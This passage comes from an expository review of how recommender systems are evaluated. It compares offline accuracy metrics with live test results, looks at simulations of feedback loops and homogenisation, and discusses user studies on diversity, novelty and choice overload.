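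The usual correction is *inverse-propensity weighting*, which gives a logged choice more weight the less likely the user was to see the item. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, multiply each logged click by $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_0$, where $\varepsilon$ is the exposure the new system would give the item and $\varepsilon_0$ is the exposure it had under the old one. In the bookshop, customers had a one in ten chance of seeing their lesser-known book, so each of those purchases counts ten times. The scores become 5 × 10 = 50 and 40 × 1 = 40, which match the live purchases. However, the estimate has high variance when exposure is rare. If the chance were one in a hundred, each purchase would count a hundred times, and the estimate would be 0 about 61% of the time and 100 or more otherwise, while the true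 figure stayed at 50. Weighting can't help with a book that nobody saw, because the log contains no purchases of it to weight.

A site can avoid estimating these chances by showing random items for a while. Researchers then keep only the visits in which the random choice matches what the new system would have shown, which discards most of the data. Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015), in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, tried this with single recommendations from a pool of 200 news articles and had 266 usable records left out of 55,587. For a list of three, only about one record in eight million would match.

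### A reversal on a news site

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy in offline tests on this Swiss news site but the worst with live readers. A *context tree*, which predicts the next article from the sequence a reader has just followed, raised the click rate by up to 35%.

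Maksai and colleagues describe three weeks of data from the site. The offline part has 227,000 clicks by about 188,000 users who saw no recommendations. The live part has 168,000 clicks, split almost equally among random recommendations, the most popular stories and the context tree.

Random recommendations did surprisingly well live. Faltings (2017), in *Big Data vs. Right Data*, explains that most visits to the site were very short, so the context tree had little to learn from, and that with little data it too tends to recommend popular stories. The reversal is therefore partly due to anonymous readers who leave after a page or two. It might not occur on a video service with years of history on each subscriber.

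Maksai and colleagues then tested whether other offline metrics could help predict live results. They tried to predict the click rate on three news sites in ten-minute intervals, and compared each prediction with a baseline that assumed a constant rate. The errors below are in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Basis of the prediction | swissinfo.ch | Yahoo | Le Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant click rate | 4.58 | 2.45 | 10.01 |
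| Accuracy alone | 5.04 | 2.90 | 5.38 |
| Accuracy, diversity, coverage and serendipity | 2.03 | 1.79 | 2.35 |

On two of the three sites, using accuracy alone predicted live results worse than using no metric. Adding the other three kinds of metric cut the error by about a quarter on Yahoo and by more than half on the other two sites, compared with the better of those two approaches. The most useful diversity metric was a form of aggregate diversity, which measures how much recommendation lists differ between users.

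Diversity, serendipity and accuracy were nearly tied as predictors on swissinfo.ch. When a statistical procedure added metrics in order of usefulness, they entered at average positions of 2.53, 2.71 and 2.82, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8. Faltings later stressed that accuracy was only the third most important predictor, which overstates the result. The formula also differed between sites and between algorithms, and Maksai and colleagues found no version that worked everywhere. A shop or news site would need its own live data before it could use one.

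### Research papers and package tours

For *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2015), Beel built a recommender into Docear, a program in which academics arrange notes and references as diagrams. The recommender showed 430,893 recommendations to 4,700 users and varied its settings at random, so Beel could compare many versions. The offline test counted papers that users had already collected or cited as the right answers. The table gives the correlation of each offline metric with live click rates and with user ratings. *Mean reciprocal rank* is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first right answer.

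| Offline metric | Correlation with click rate | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Precision@3 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Precision@10 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

All four metrics matched users' opinions of the recommendations more closely than they matched click rates. If satisfaction is the goal, this is a point in favour of offline accuracy, although the study is best known for criticising it.

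The offline test did worst on a method that recommended papers about academic writing to everybody. Live users clicked on a respectable 4% or so of these recommendations, but the method's offline score was close to zero. People seldom cite a writing guide in their research, even if it helped them. The offline test also scored recommendations based on the words in users' notes four to ten times as high as those based on their citations, although the live difference was slight.

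Offline testing did better at comparing settings within one method. Ignoring common words such as "the" scored better both offline and live, and the best number of words for describing a user's interests was close, at 101 to 250 offline and 26 to 100 live. The three main methods also ranked in the same order offline and live. The results support only the conclusion that offline scores exaggerate differences and can make a decent method look worthless. Beel went further and concluded that offline evaluation is probably unsuitable for research-paper recommenders.

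In *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, Peska and Vojtas (2020) scored 800 versions of a recommender for a Czech travel agency on 18 offline metrics, including diversity and novelty. Of these versions, 547 were on the frontier, so the offline scores alone ruled out less than a third. They then picked twelve versions with very high or very low scores and ran them live for a month, with 4,287 users.

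The results depended on how much of the site a user had already seen. Among newcomers, accuracy metrics such as nDCG had a moderate positive correlation with click rate, and novelty (here the share of suggested tours that the user had not yet opened) had a negative one. Among users who had opened 16 or more tours, both correlations changed sign, and the correlation for diversity also became more favourable. Peska and Vojtas suggest that these users had already found the obvious choices. This is plausible, but the reversal is based on very few clicks. The whole experiment produced only 928, or about 77 per version, and most came from newcomers.

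Among users who had opened up to five tours, the most and least successful versions had the same nDCG, 0.21, but click rates of 1.12% and 0.56%. Both recommended tours similar to those the user had viewed. The less successful version never repeated a tour the user had already opened, and Peska and Vojtas blame excessive novelty for its low click rate, though the two versions also weighted users' histories differently. Another pair differed only in that one version added an MMR re-ranking step. This step raised intra-list distance from 0.79 to 0.86 and left nDCG at 0.05. The click rate fell from 0.89% to 0.63%, but there were so few clicks that the fall could be chance.

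Peska and Vojtas also trained a model to predict click rates from the offline metrics. It had some success on the existing data. When they put the versions with the highest predicted click rates live, these got a click rate of 0.69%, against 0.64% for the previous best, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Where more recall meant more sales

The best evidence that offline accuracy predicts live results comes from a much larger experiment. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested a recommender for two weeks in 2024 at OTTO, a German online shop. They trained a single model to predict both which product a shopper will click next and whether the shopper will order it, with an adjustable balance between the two aims. Five random groups of users each got a different balance, with about 5.3 million impressions per group.

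The two offline metrics were recall@20 and *order density*, the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. Wilm and Normann estimated how much each live result changed when either metric rose by 1%.

| Offline metric, up 1% | Live result | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
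| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

At OTTO, a 1% rise in recall predicted a rise of about 1% in clicks. Each click became slightly less likely to end in an order, but the extra clicks outweighed this, for a net gain of roughly 0.7% in orders per impression. Along the frontier between recall and order density, giving up some order density for more recall was the efficient way to sell more. Optimizing for accuracy alone would therefore have moved OTTO's recommender in the right direction.

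Offline and live results were more likely to agree in this experiment than on swissinfo.ch, for two reasons. The offline task, predicting the next click in a shopping session, closely resembled the live one. The five groups also used the same model at different settings, so any bias in the log probably affected them all similarly. Wilm and Normann did not test whether recall would correctly rank a popularity list against a personalised model. The experiment had millions of impressions but compared only five settings. Order density measures purchases, so the result is not evidence for or against trading accuracy for diversity.

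Peska and Vojtas describe a 2017 job recommendation competition in which offline results also mostly predicted live ones. Teams tuned their systems on stored data, and the organisers then invited some of them to continue live, where most kept their offline ranking.

### Gains that shrink on the way to the user

Companies often report offline and live gains together. *Beyond the Flat Sequence* (2026) describes a new model for the AppGallery app store that raised AUC (the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one) from 0.8880 to 0.8929. In a seven-day A/B test, revenue per thousand impressions rose by 1.99%, so a tiny offline gain can be worth money. *PAIR* (2026) reports a large offline gain in candidate generation for a LinkedIn system that suggests people to paying members. The live gain was smaller because a separate ranking model still decided what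 users saw.

We can't tell from either case how often offline gains carry over to live results, because companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. Estimating that requires a list of attempts. Data Science Central reports on such a comparison at the travel site Booking.com, where the correlation between a model's offline improvement and its effect on business results such as bookings was about −0.1, or almost zero. One explanation is saturation, meaning that after years of improvements to a system, the remaining gains in prediction may be too small to change what people book.

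### Correcting for time and popularity

If the log's biases cause the mismatch, offline metrics that correct for them should reduce it. Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, tested two corrections on five live services, four selling goods and one offering video. The first lets the recommender use only what each user did before the hidden choice. The second gives hits on popular items less credit by dividing the credit for each hit by the item's popularity raised to a power $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.3$, a hit on an item with a hundredth of another's popularity gets about four times the credit, whereas a full correction, with $\beta = 1$, would give it a hundred times the credit.

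Each service ran five versions of one algorithm for 18 days. Ordinary recall picked the version with the best click rate in 12.86% of cases, worse than the 20% expected from guessing. With both repairs and $\beta$ at 0.3, it picked the best version in 34.29% of cases. Penalising popularity more heavily did not keep improving the choice, which makes sense if people really do like some bestsellers.

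These percentages are less precise than they look. They represent 9 and 24 successes out of 70, from 14 list lengths on each of five services, and results for lists of nine and ten items on the same service are hardly independent. Kasalický and colleagues also picked 0.3 as the best of 21 values on the same data, so the success rate on a new service should be lower. Even on this data, selecting by the repaired metric gave the wrong version about two times in three.

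Jeunen and colleagues report a stronger result from a large platform. Their propensity-weighted version of DCG correlated strongly with live rewards over time, even where some of its assumptions did not hold. The same was not true of nDCG, which divides each user's DCG by the best score possible for that user. This division can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose one user would click one item and another would click five, and each gets a list of five. A system that puts the first user's item on top and shows the second user nothing they would click averages an nDCG of 0.50 from one click. A system that shows the first user nothing they would click and fills the second user's top two places with items they would click averages 0.28 from two clicks. A service that wants clicks should prefer the second system. When comparing two versions in an A/B test, though, Jeunen and colleagues found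 that both metrics usually ranked the versions correctly.

In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) isolated the effect of missing data without a live test. They ranked 97 configurations of standard recommenders on ordinary MovieLens data, then ranked them again on a much fuller set of judgements, in which 51 users said how interested they were in films pooled from several recommenders. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For films of strong interest, the best offline design reached 0.29 in a top ten and 0.43 in a top hundred. Ignoring ties, the two rankings would put a random pair of recommenders in the same order about 65% of the time for a top ten and 72% for a top hundred, compared with 50% by chance.

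The offline design that agreed best overall with the fuller data ranked two of the best configurations on that data only 38th and 40th. Offline data seem better at showing whether a recommender finds good films somewhere in a long list than whether it puts them at the top, where people look. The 51 active MovieLens users are a small and unusual sample, but the offline ranking was unreliable even without the effects of layout, mood or other features of a live service.

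### Offline accuracy as a filter

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes industry evaluation as a funnel in which offline estimates remove most candidates and only a few reach live users. Live tests can need millions of people and several weeks to detect a small effect, so companies have little choice but to filter offline first. The studies suggest that this works tolerably when the candidates are versions of one model, the offline task resembles the live one and the test follows the order of events. It can still discard the best candidate, and the results of Kasalický and colleagues show that comparing versions of one model is not enough to prevent this.

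The funnel is least reliable for a new kind of recommender, especially one meant to show people things they would not otherwise find. Docear's writing guides would not have passed it. A sensible safeguard is to send a few low-scoring but different candidates to the live stage, and to show some random items so that the next log covers more of the catalogue.

Good live results don't prove that users are satisfied either. Docear's users clicked 9.14% of the recommendations they requested and 3.67% of those the program showed unprompted, but they rated both about the same, between 2.8 and 2.9 on average. Across versions of the recommender, clicks and ratings correlated fairly well (0.78), but a version could still gain clicks without pleasing users more. At OTTO, the settings that drew the most clicks also had the fewest orders per click, and even an order doesn't show whether the customer was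 later happy with the purchase.

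## Simulations of the feedback loop

Live tests rarely last long enough to show what happens when a recommender trains for years on choices it has influenced. Researchers therefore simulate the feedback loop, with software in place of users. They can run the same population with and without a recommender, which is impossible with real people, but the results depend on how they assume people choose.

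### How a simulation works

*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a software toolkit for such work, describes a loop that many simulations share. The researcher first gives each simulated user a set of preferences that the recommender can't see. Each round then has four steps:

1. The recommender estimates how much each user would like each item.
2. It shows each user the items with the highest estimates, sometimes with a few random ones mixed in.
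3. Each user picks an item by a *choice rule*, a formula that might combine the user's preferences with the item's place in the list.
4. The recommender adds the new choices to its data and retrains.

Suppose a service has two films, X and Y, and 100 viewers who like both equally and watch one a week. The service makes no recommendations in the first week, and by chance 52 viewers watch X and 48 watch Y. From then on, it recommends whichever film has more views so far. Half of the viewers follow the recommendation, and the other half split evenly between the two films.

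| Week | Views of X | Views of Y | X's share of all views so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 67% |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 69% |

X's lead grows from 4 views to 154, although nobody prefers it. The system also appears to become more accurate, but only because viewers follow its suggestions. Predicting X for everyone would have been right 52% of the time in the first week and is right 75% of the time from the second week on.

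If the service instead recommended each film in proportion to its past views, X would get 51 views in the second week and its lead would fade. The lead grows only because sorting gives all the exposure to the film with slightly more views.

### Homogenisation and lost utility

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users, with ten new items added at each step. Each user consumed one item per step and never the same one twice. The study compared four standard recommenders with random recommendations and with an "ideal" recommender that knew what each user would like. The four standard recommenders ranked items by popularity, by attributes, by friends' choices, or by *matrix factorisation*, a method that infers hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's choices.

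People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so Chaney and colleagues used the ideal recommender as a baseline. They paired each user with the one whom the recommender treated as most similar, then calculated the pair's *Jaccard index*, the number of items that both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them consumed. Two viewers who each watched ten films, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33. Homogenisation is the amount by which a pair's score exceeds its score under the ideal recommender.

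When the recommenders trained only once, overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, all four standard recommenders raised overlap above that level without a matching gain in utility. Users who lost more utility relative to the ideal also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may lose most, because a simple model represents them poorly. Overlap may not have caused the loss, since a poor model of someone's tastes could produce both.

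The choice rule gives the recommender a lot of influence over what users pick. Users choose the item with the highest value after dividing by $n^{0.8}$, where $n$ is its position in the list. The second item must be worth 74% more to the user than the first to be chosen over it, and the tenth over six times as much. Users also know about 98% of every item's value in advance, so they would nearly always find their favourite if position had no effect. The recommender adds almost no information about an item and influences users mainly through what it ranks at the top. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other forms of the position effect.

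The *T-RECS* researchers repeated the simulation 400 times for each recommender and got similar results, but the result is more sensitive to the definition of homogenisation. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), from the same group, changed one line of code among hundreds to pair users by their true preferences instead of the recommender's estimates. Matrix factorisation and attribute matching then homogenised users *less* than the ideal recommender did.

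A likely reason is that a recommender gives similar lists to people it considers similar, so pairing users by its own estimates selects the pairs with the most overlap. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, which avoids this problem, all four standard recommenders still produced more overlap than the ideal one. Popularity ranking produced the most and attribute matching the least. The claim that recommenders make the whole population more alike is therefore better supported than the claim about nearest neighbours.

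### Accuracy in simulated live use

Simulations can also test whether offline accuracy predicts live results when the log has no bias. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, tried eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, most of which had 1,000 users and 1,700 items. The recommenders trained on 100,000 ratings of randomly chosen items, then made recommendations and retrained until they had collected another 100,000 ratings.

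Offline accuracy correlated with the average rating of the recommended items in all six environments, but past a certain point ratings improved very little as nDCG rose. Krauth and colleagues question the value of pursuing small gains in accuracy where data are plentiful.

Some recommenders did much better live than expected from their offline scores. In one environment simulated by Krauth and colleagues, users came to like topics they saw often, but got bored if a topic came up too many times in a short period. Recommending the items with the highest average rating had about the same nDCG as recommending at random, but it earned much higher ratings. Users' tastes had moved towards what the system showed them, and the average appeal of two topics rose from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale. When the researchers held tastes fixed, the same method did no better than chance. It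 is debatable whether changing people's tastes to match the recommendations serves them better.

Retraining can also correct a recommender's mistakes. A neural model called AutoRec barely beat random recommendations at first, but quickly caught up with the best systems after retraining on ratings of its own recommendations.

To test exploration, Krauth and colleagues started two versions of matrix factorisation with only 1,000 ratings, an average of one per user, and added some randomness to their recommendations. This improved both versions' predictions across the whole catalogue. One form of exploration also raised the ratings of recommended items in the version that adjusts its own settings as data arrive, but in the other version, ratings fell as randomness increased. The researchers ran each combination only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

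These are favourable conditions for offline testing. The initial ratings came from a random sample, which removes the bias that distorts tests on real logs, and in four of the six environments users had to consume whatever the system recommended. The correlation shows that offline accuracy can be a good guide when the data are sound, but most services don't have such data.

### Two years of following recommendations

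In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) based their simulation on the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The Last.fm items were 9,254 artists. The 1,448 Amazon items appear to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than individual products. Each simulated user made as many choices per day as the corresponding real person had.

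The researchers tested eight recommenders over two simulated years and retrained them every month. They varied the *adoption rate* from 0 to 1. This is the share of choices that users make from the recommender's top 20. Users made their other choices from a pool in which 40% of items were popular with everyone, 40% were the ones they had consumed most, and 20% were new to them.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening more evenly over artists, whichever recommender they used. On Amazon this effect was weak, and with some recommenders individual diversity dipped slightly at intermediate rates. Aggregate diversity on Amazon generally fell as adoption rose. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini index of purchases across items rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee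 purchases by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Aggregate diversity changed much less on Last.fm.

When Barlacchi and colleagues instead followed users month by month at a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell steadily in both datasets under every recommender. The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The invented figures below are Gini indices for one user's consumption, so higher values mean less diversity.

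| Adoption rate | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the last month, the user who relies more on recommendations consumes a more varied set of items than the other user, but both consume a less varied set than they did in the first month.

Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory", which goes too far. Comparing simulated users who differ only in how much they follow recommendations isolates the recommendations' effect, and in that comparison the Last.fm gain remains after two years. Diversity declined over time at every adoption rate tested, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause of the decline. The choice rule may also contribute, because simulated users who choose for themselves keep returning to what they have consumed most.

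The diversity measure may add to the decline. It is a Gini index of how often a person has consumed each item, leaving out items they have never consumed. Suppose a shopper buys coffee every other time and something new in between. After four purchases the counts are 2, 1 and 1, and the index is 0.17. After twenty, the shopper has bought coffee ten times and ten other things once each, and the index is 0.41. By this measure purchases have become less diverse, although the shopper's habits are the same and they have tried more products.

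The measure can also exaggerate gains. Under SpectralCF, Last.fm users spread their plays more evenly, but Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to users shifting plays among artists they already listened to rather than to real exploration. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the group, applied a very similar model to the Amazon data alone and concluded that the feedback loop *increases* individual diversity, mainly among medium and heavy buyers.

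### Lasting effects and retraining

In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) tracked several measures over 50 rounds. They tested eight algorithms and a popularity ranking on four datasets of films, music and shop products. In each round, every user picked one item at random from a list of 30 and usually rated it about 4 out of 5, and the algorithms retrained.

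Aggregate diversity fell with nearly every algorithm. Since the simulated users had no preferences among the items on their lists, the narrowing came from the recommenders, which had learned their first patterns from real ratings. The most accurate algorithms tended to cover less of the catalogue, but not all of them favoured popular items. iALS, one of the most accurate, mostly avoided blockbusters and seldom recommended the most obscure items.

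Holzleitner and colleagues expected accuracy scores to rise simply because data accumulated. Each of the 50 rounds added one simulated choice per user, so by the end random picks from the recommenders' own lists made up about 59% of the data for the product review site Epinions and 84% for Amazon Music. A higher nDCG on such data would not mean that users were better served.

They also tested two kinds of re-ranking, one that promotes less popular items and one that matches each list to the popularity of the user's past choices. On the larger of two MovieLens datasets, both reduced popularity bias throughout the 50 rounds, but only when the re-ranking had a high weight. On Epinions they often had little effect. Retraining therefore doesn't necessarily cancel out a correction. Because the simulated users choose at random, the results don't show whether users would prefer the corrected lists.

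In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021) measured popularity bias without retraining the model. Their simulated users picked at random from the lists of a large commercial recommender as each user's history grew. Starting from a random item, the users' first choices averaged around the 83rd percentile of popularity, and the average was still about the 83rd after 50 steps. The initial bias towards popular items therefore doesn't need a feedback loop. Together with Chaney and colleagues' finding that homogenisation faded after a single training, this suggests that these effects grow mainly through repeated retraining.

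### How far the assumptions decide the result

Winecoff and colleagues compared four earlier simulation studies of filter bubbles. Two attributed the bubbles to the algorithms, and two to users' own preferences and behaviour. In one of the second pair, users liked an item more each time they interacted with it, so narrowing was partly built into the model. The four studies also defined homogenisation differently, so Winecoff and colleagues could not tell which assumption caused the disagreement.

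Starting from real data doesn't remove the problem, because researchers filter the data first. Barlacchi and colleagues kept only people who were active in at least three months of each year, about 20% of the original Amazon sample and 37% of the Last.fm sample. This filter excludes occasional users and anyone who got bored and left.

The results also depend on whether the catalogue changes. It is fixed in the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues and by Holzleitner and colleagues, so an early favourite never competes with new releases. Anwar and colleagues added new items in every round and let users consume each item only once. In their simulation, recommenders based on past behaviour made users more alike but hardly changed how varied each user's consumption was. *T-RECS* also includes a test in which creators make more of whatever users previously chose from them. Each creator's output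 narrowed under every recommender, even a random one, so the creators' assumed behaviour was enough to cause narrowing.

Finally, simulated users never leave and keep choosing items however poor the lists are. Apart from the boredom in Krauth and colleagues' model, they don't tire of a style as Knight's listeners do. On a real service, some dissatisfied users would cancel, and the recommender would then train mostly on the choices of those who stayed. This could make its recommendations even narrower while its accuracy score improved. A company that noticed the cancellations might change the system, but none of these simulations includes that response.

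## What users say in studies and surveys

Researchers also show recommendations to real people and ask what they think, since simulations can't measure opinions. These answers are more direct evidence of satisfaction than clicks. But most studies ask for a single judgement just after people see a list, before they have watched or read anything on it.

### Merging two rankings

*Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005), an influential early study, started from a fault in Amazon's recommendations. If a customer had bought several novels by Hermann Hesse, the top five recommendations might all be books by Hesse. Amazon recommended only Robert Heinlein's books to one of the researchers and only Tolkien's to another. The team expected diminishing returns from each further book by the same author.

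Their remedy, *topic diversification*, is a greedy re-ranking method like MMR, but it combines ranks instead of scores. It takes the recommender's 50 best books and selects ten. The top book keeps its place. For each later place, the system measures how similar every remaining book is to the books already chosen, using Amazon's subject categories, and ranks the remaining books from least to most similar. It then calculates

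$$\text{combined rank} = (1-\Theta) \times \text{relevance rank} + \Theta \times \text{dissimilarity rank}$$

and picks the book with the lowest result. The *diversification factor* $\Theta$ sets how much variety counts. Suppose a Tolkien novel holds first place and four books remain.

| Book | Relevance rank | Dissimilarity rank | Combined rank, Θ = 0.2 | Combined rank, Θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
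| Second Tolkien novel | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Travel book | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fantasy by another author | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Historical novel | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The travel book takes second place at any factor above 0.25. Because the method uses ranks, the designer doesn't have to put relevance and similarity on a common scale. But it ignores how large the gaps in relevance are, so the travel book would still take second place at a factor of 0.4 even if its relevance score were far below the Tolkien novel's.

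### Less accurate lists that some readers preferred

Ziegler and colleagues collected ratings from BookCrossing, a site whose members pass books on to one another. Removing rarely mentioned books and members with few ratings left 361,349 ratings of 6,708 books by 10,339 people. They diversified the lists of two standard recommenders. *User-based collaborative filtering* finds people with similar ratings and suggests what those people liked. *Item-based collaborative filtering* suggests books that people tend to rate the same way as the books a member already likes.

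In offline tests, precision and recall fell for both recommenders as the factor rose, and fell further for the item-based one. The drop was steepest between factors of 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers suspect that below 0.2 the method mostly reordered the same ten books, which affects neither metric. Even at 0.4, no more than three of the ten books changed on average.

The researchers then surveyed members, and 2,125 people completed the survey, about a fifth of those in the dataset. Each saw one list of ten books, from one of the two recommenders at one of six factors between 0 and 0.9, so about 177 people judged each type of list. They rated the individual books, said whether the list reflected a narrow or a broad range of their reading interests, and rated the whole list from 1 to 5.

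| | Item-based lists | User-based lists |
|---|---|---|
| Precision without diversification | 3.64% | 3.69% |
| Recall without diversification | 7.32% | 5.76% |
| Ratings of individual books | Lower at high factors | Lower at high factors, but above item-based at every factor |
| Perceived range of interests | Jumps by a factor of 0.3, then barely changes | Rises gradually |
| Satisfaction with the whole list | Peaks at 0.4, and is lower at 0.9 than at 0 | No measurable change |

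Users were most satisfied with item-based lists at a diversification factor that had already lowered accuracy considerably. A designer who looked only at precision and recall would have left those lists undiversified.

The evidence for this peak is weak, however. It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. Average satisfaction for all twelve types of list was between 3 and 3.6. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about one point, a comparison of two groups this size would reliably detect only differences of 0.3 points or more, half of that range.

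Diversification had no measurable benefit for people who got user-based lists. They noticed a significantly wider range only at diversification factors above 0.5, and at those levels the individual books appealed to them less. People with item-based lists noticed the wider range at lower factors, but saw little difference between moderate and extreme diversification. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that people perceive variety only up to a point, and that readers who dislike the books on a list may also rate its range lower.

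The survey also differed from the offline comparison of the two recommenders: item-based lists had higher recall offline, but readers gave higher ratings to the books on user-based lists. The way the researchers coded answers may explain part of this difference. They coded interest in a book from 1 to 4 and "already read" as 5, so a list could score well by including books the reader had finished. Ratings may also have fallen under diversification partly because readers had read fewer of the books, rather than because fewer interested them.

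Finally, the researchers found that ratings of the individual books and the perceived range both predicted satisfaction with the whole list, and together explained about 30% of the variation. This is evidence that people judge a list by more than its individual items. But the question about range was about the reader's own interests, so the result supports calibration at least as much as diversity for its own sake.

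### From measured to perceived diversity

Users may not notice when re-ranking makes a list more diverse, and even if they do, they may not be more satisfied. Researchers therefore use *path models*, which draw on questionnaire answers to estimate separately how a list affects perceptions and how those perceptions affect satisfaction. *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) sets out a general framework of this kind, in which users' perceptions and experience connect a system's features to what people do. Suppose, with invented figures, that diversifying a list raises perceived diversity by 0.5 points, and that each point of perceived diversity adds 0.4 to satisfaction, for an effect of +0.20. If the same change lowers perceived accuracy by 0.3 points, and each point of perceived accuracy adds 0.6 to satisfaction, the effect through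 accuracy is −0.18. The total effect is only +0.02, so a simple comparison of average satisfaction would miss both effects. The evidence is weaker for the later links in these models. Random assignment shows that the list changed people's perceptions, but the link from perceived diversity to satisfaction is estimated from answers that the same person gave at the same time, and someone in a good mood may rate both highly.

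Path models have helped separate the effects of novelty and diversity, which designers often try to increase together. In a 2014 study led by Michael Ekstrand, users of the film site MovieLens compared lists from different algorithms. They tended to be more satisfied with lists that seemed more diverse, but less satisfied with lists that seemed more novel. Kim (2021) reviews this and later work in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* and finds that the direct effect of novelty is disputed, since other studies report a positive one. The studies agree that novelty has an indirect benefit, because unfamiliar items make a list seem more diverse, which makes it more satisfying.

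Novelty could plausibly lower users' opinion of a list in a study that asks them to judge it immediately, because they have little basis for judging films they don't know. The earlier finding that familiar items raise confidence in a recommender is consistent with this. Users might think better of the list a month later, after watching the films, but they would already have marked it down for novelty in the questionnaire.

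MovieLens later let its users choose their algorithm in everyday use. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) reports that 25% of users tried the switch. Most of them sampled a few algorithms and then settled on one. Matrix factorisation was the most popular choice, closely followed by an item-based method, and both were far more popular than a non-personalised ranking by average rating. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but those differences did not directly predict which one a user chose. The result is good evidence that people want personalised lists, but it gives designers no reason to think that raising a particular diversity score would win users over. It also doesn't cover the three-quarters of users who never tried the switch.

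Presentation can also change how diverse a list seems. Kim asked 94 paid online workers to choose a film with each of two interfaces. The first mixed exploratory items, which the system shows to learn about a user's tastes, into ordinary recommendations without labelling them. The second put them in a separate list with an explanation of their purpose. The workers rated the second interface higher for novelty, diversity, transparency, trust and satisfaction, and they left more feedback on its exploratory items. In the study's path model, exploration improved people's opinions only in the second interface.

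Openness may well be better for users, but this experiment is unusually prone to *demand effects*, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Each worker saw both interfaces, one of which stated its purpose. Ziegler and colleagues guarded against this problem by hiding their main questions among less important ones and showing each person only one list. Kim's open version also gave the items an explanation and a separate place, so it isn't clear which of these changes people liked.

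### Choosing among many good films

A long list of attractive films can make choosing harder and leave people less happy with what they pick, an effect called *choice overload*. The model of consumption constraints discussed earlier omits this effect because it assumes that a viewer can pick the best film on the screen without effort.

Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding choice overload in recommender systems*, gave people either five or twenty film recommendations. Larger sets of good films were more attractive but harder to choose from. These effects offset each other, so people were not necessarily more satisfied with a film chosen from twenty than with one chosen from five. Adding more high-scoring items can therefore make a list look better without making people more satisfied with what they choose.

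Similarity between options is one suggested cause of choice difficulty. Choosing between a light comedy and a war film is easy if you know your mood, but choosing between two light comedies with the same predicted rating is hard. In *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists*, Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2011) used the hidden dimensions of taste that matrix factorisation infers to vary the similarity of a list's items while keeping the list equally attractive. Suppose there are two such dimensions, roughly humour and spectacle, and a viewer values both equally. A film's predicted appeal is then the sum of its values on the two.

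| Film | Humour | Spectacle | Predicted appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comedy | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Second comedy | 3.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| War film | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

A list with the first comedy and the war film has the same total appeal as a list with both comedies, but its films are much less similar. Comparing such lists separates the benefit of variety from the loss of accuracy that usually comes with it. Ziegler and colleagues could not do this because their diversified lists were also less accurate.

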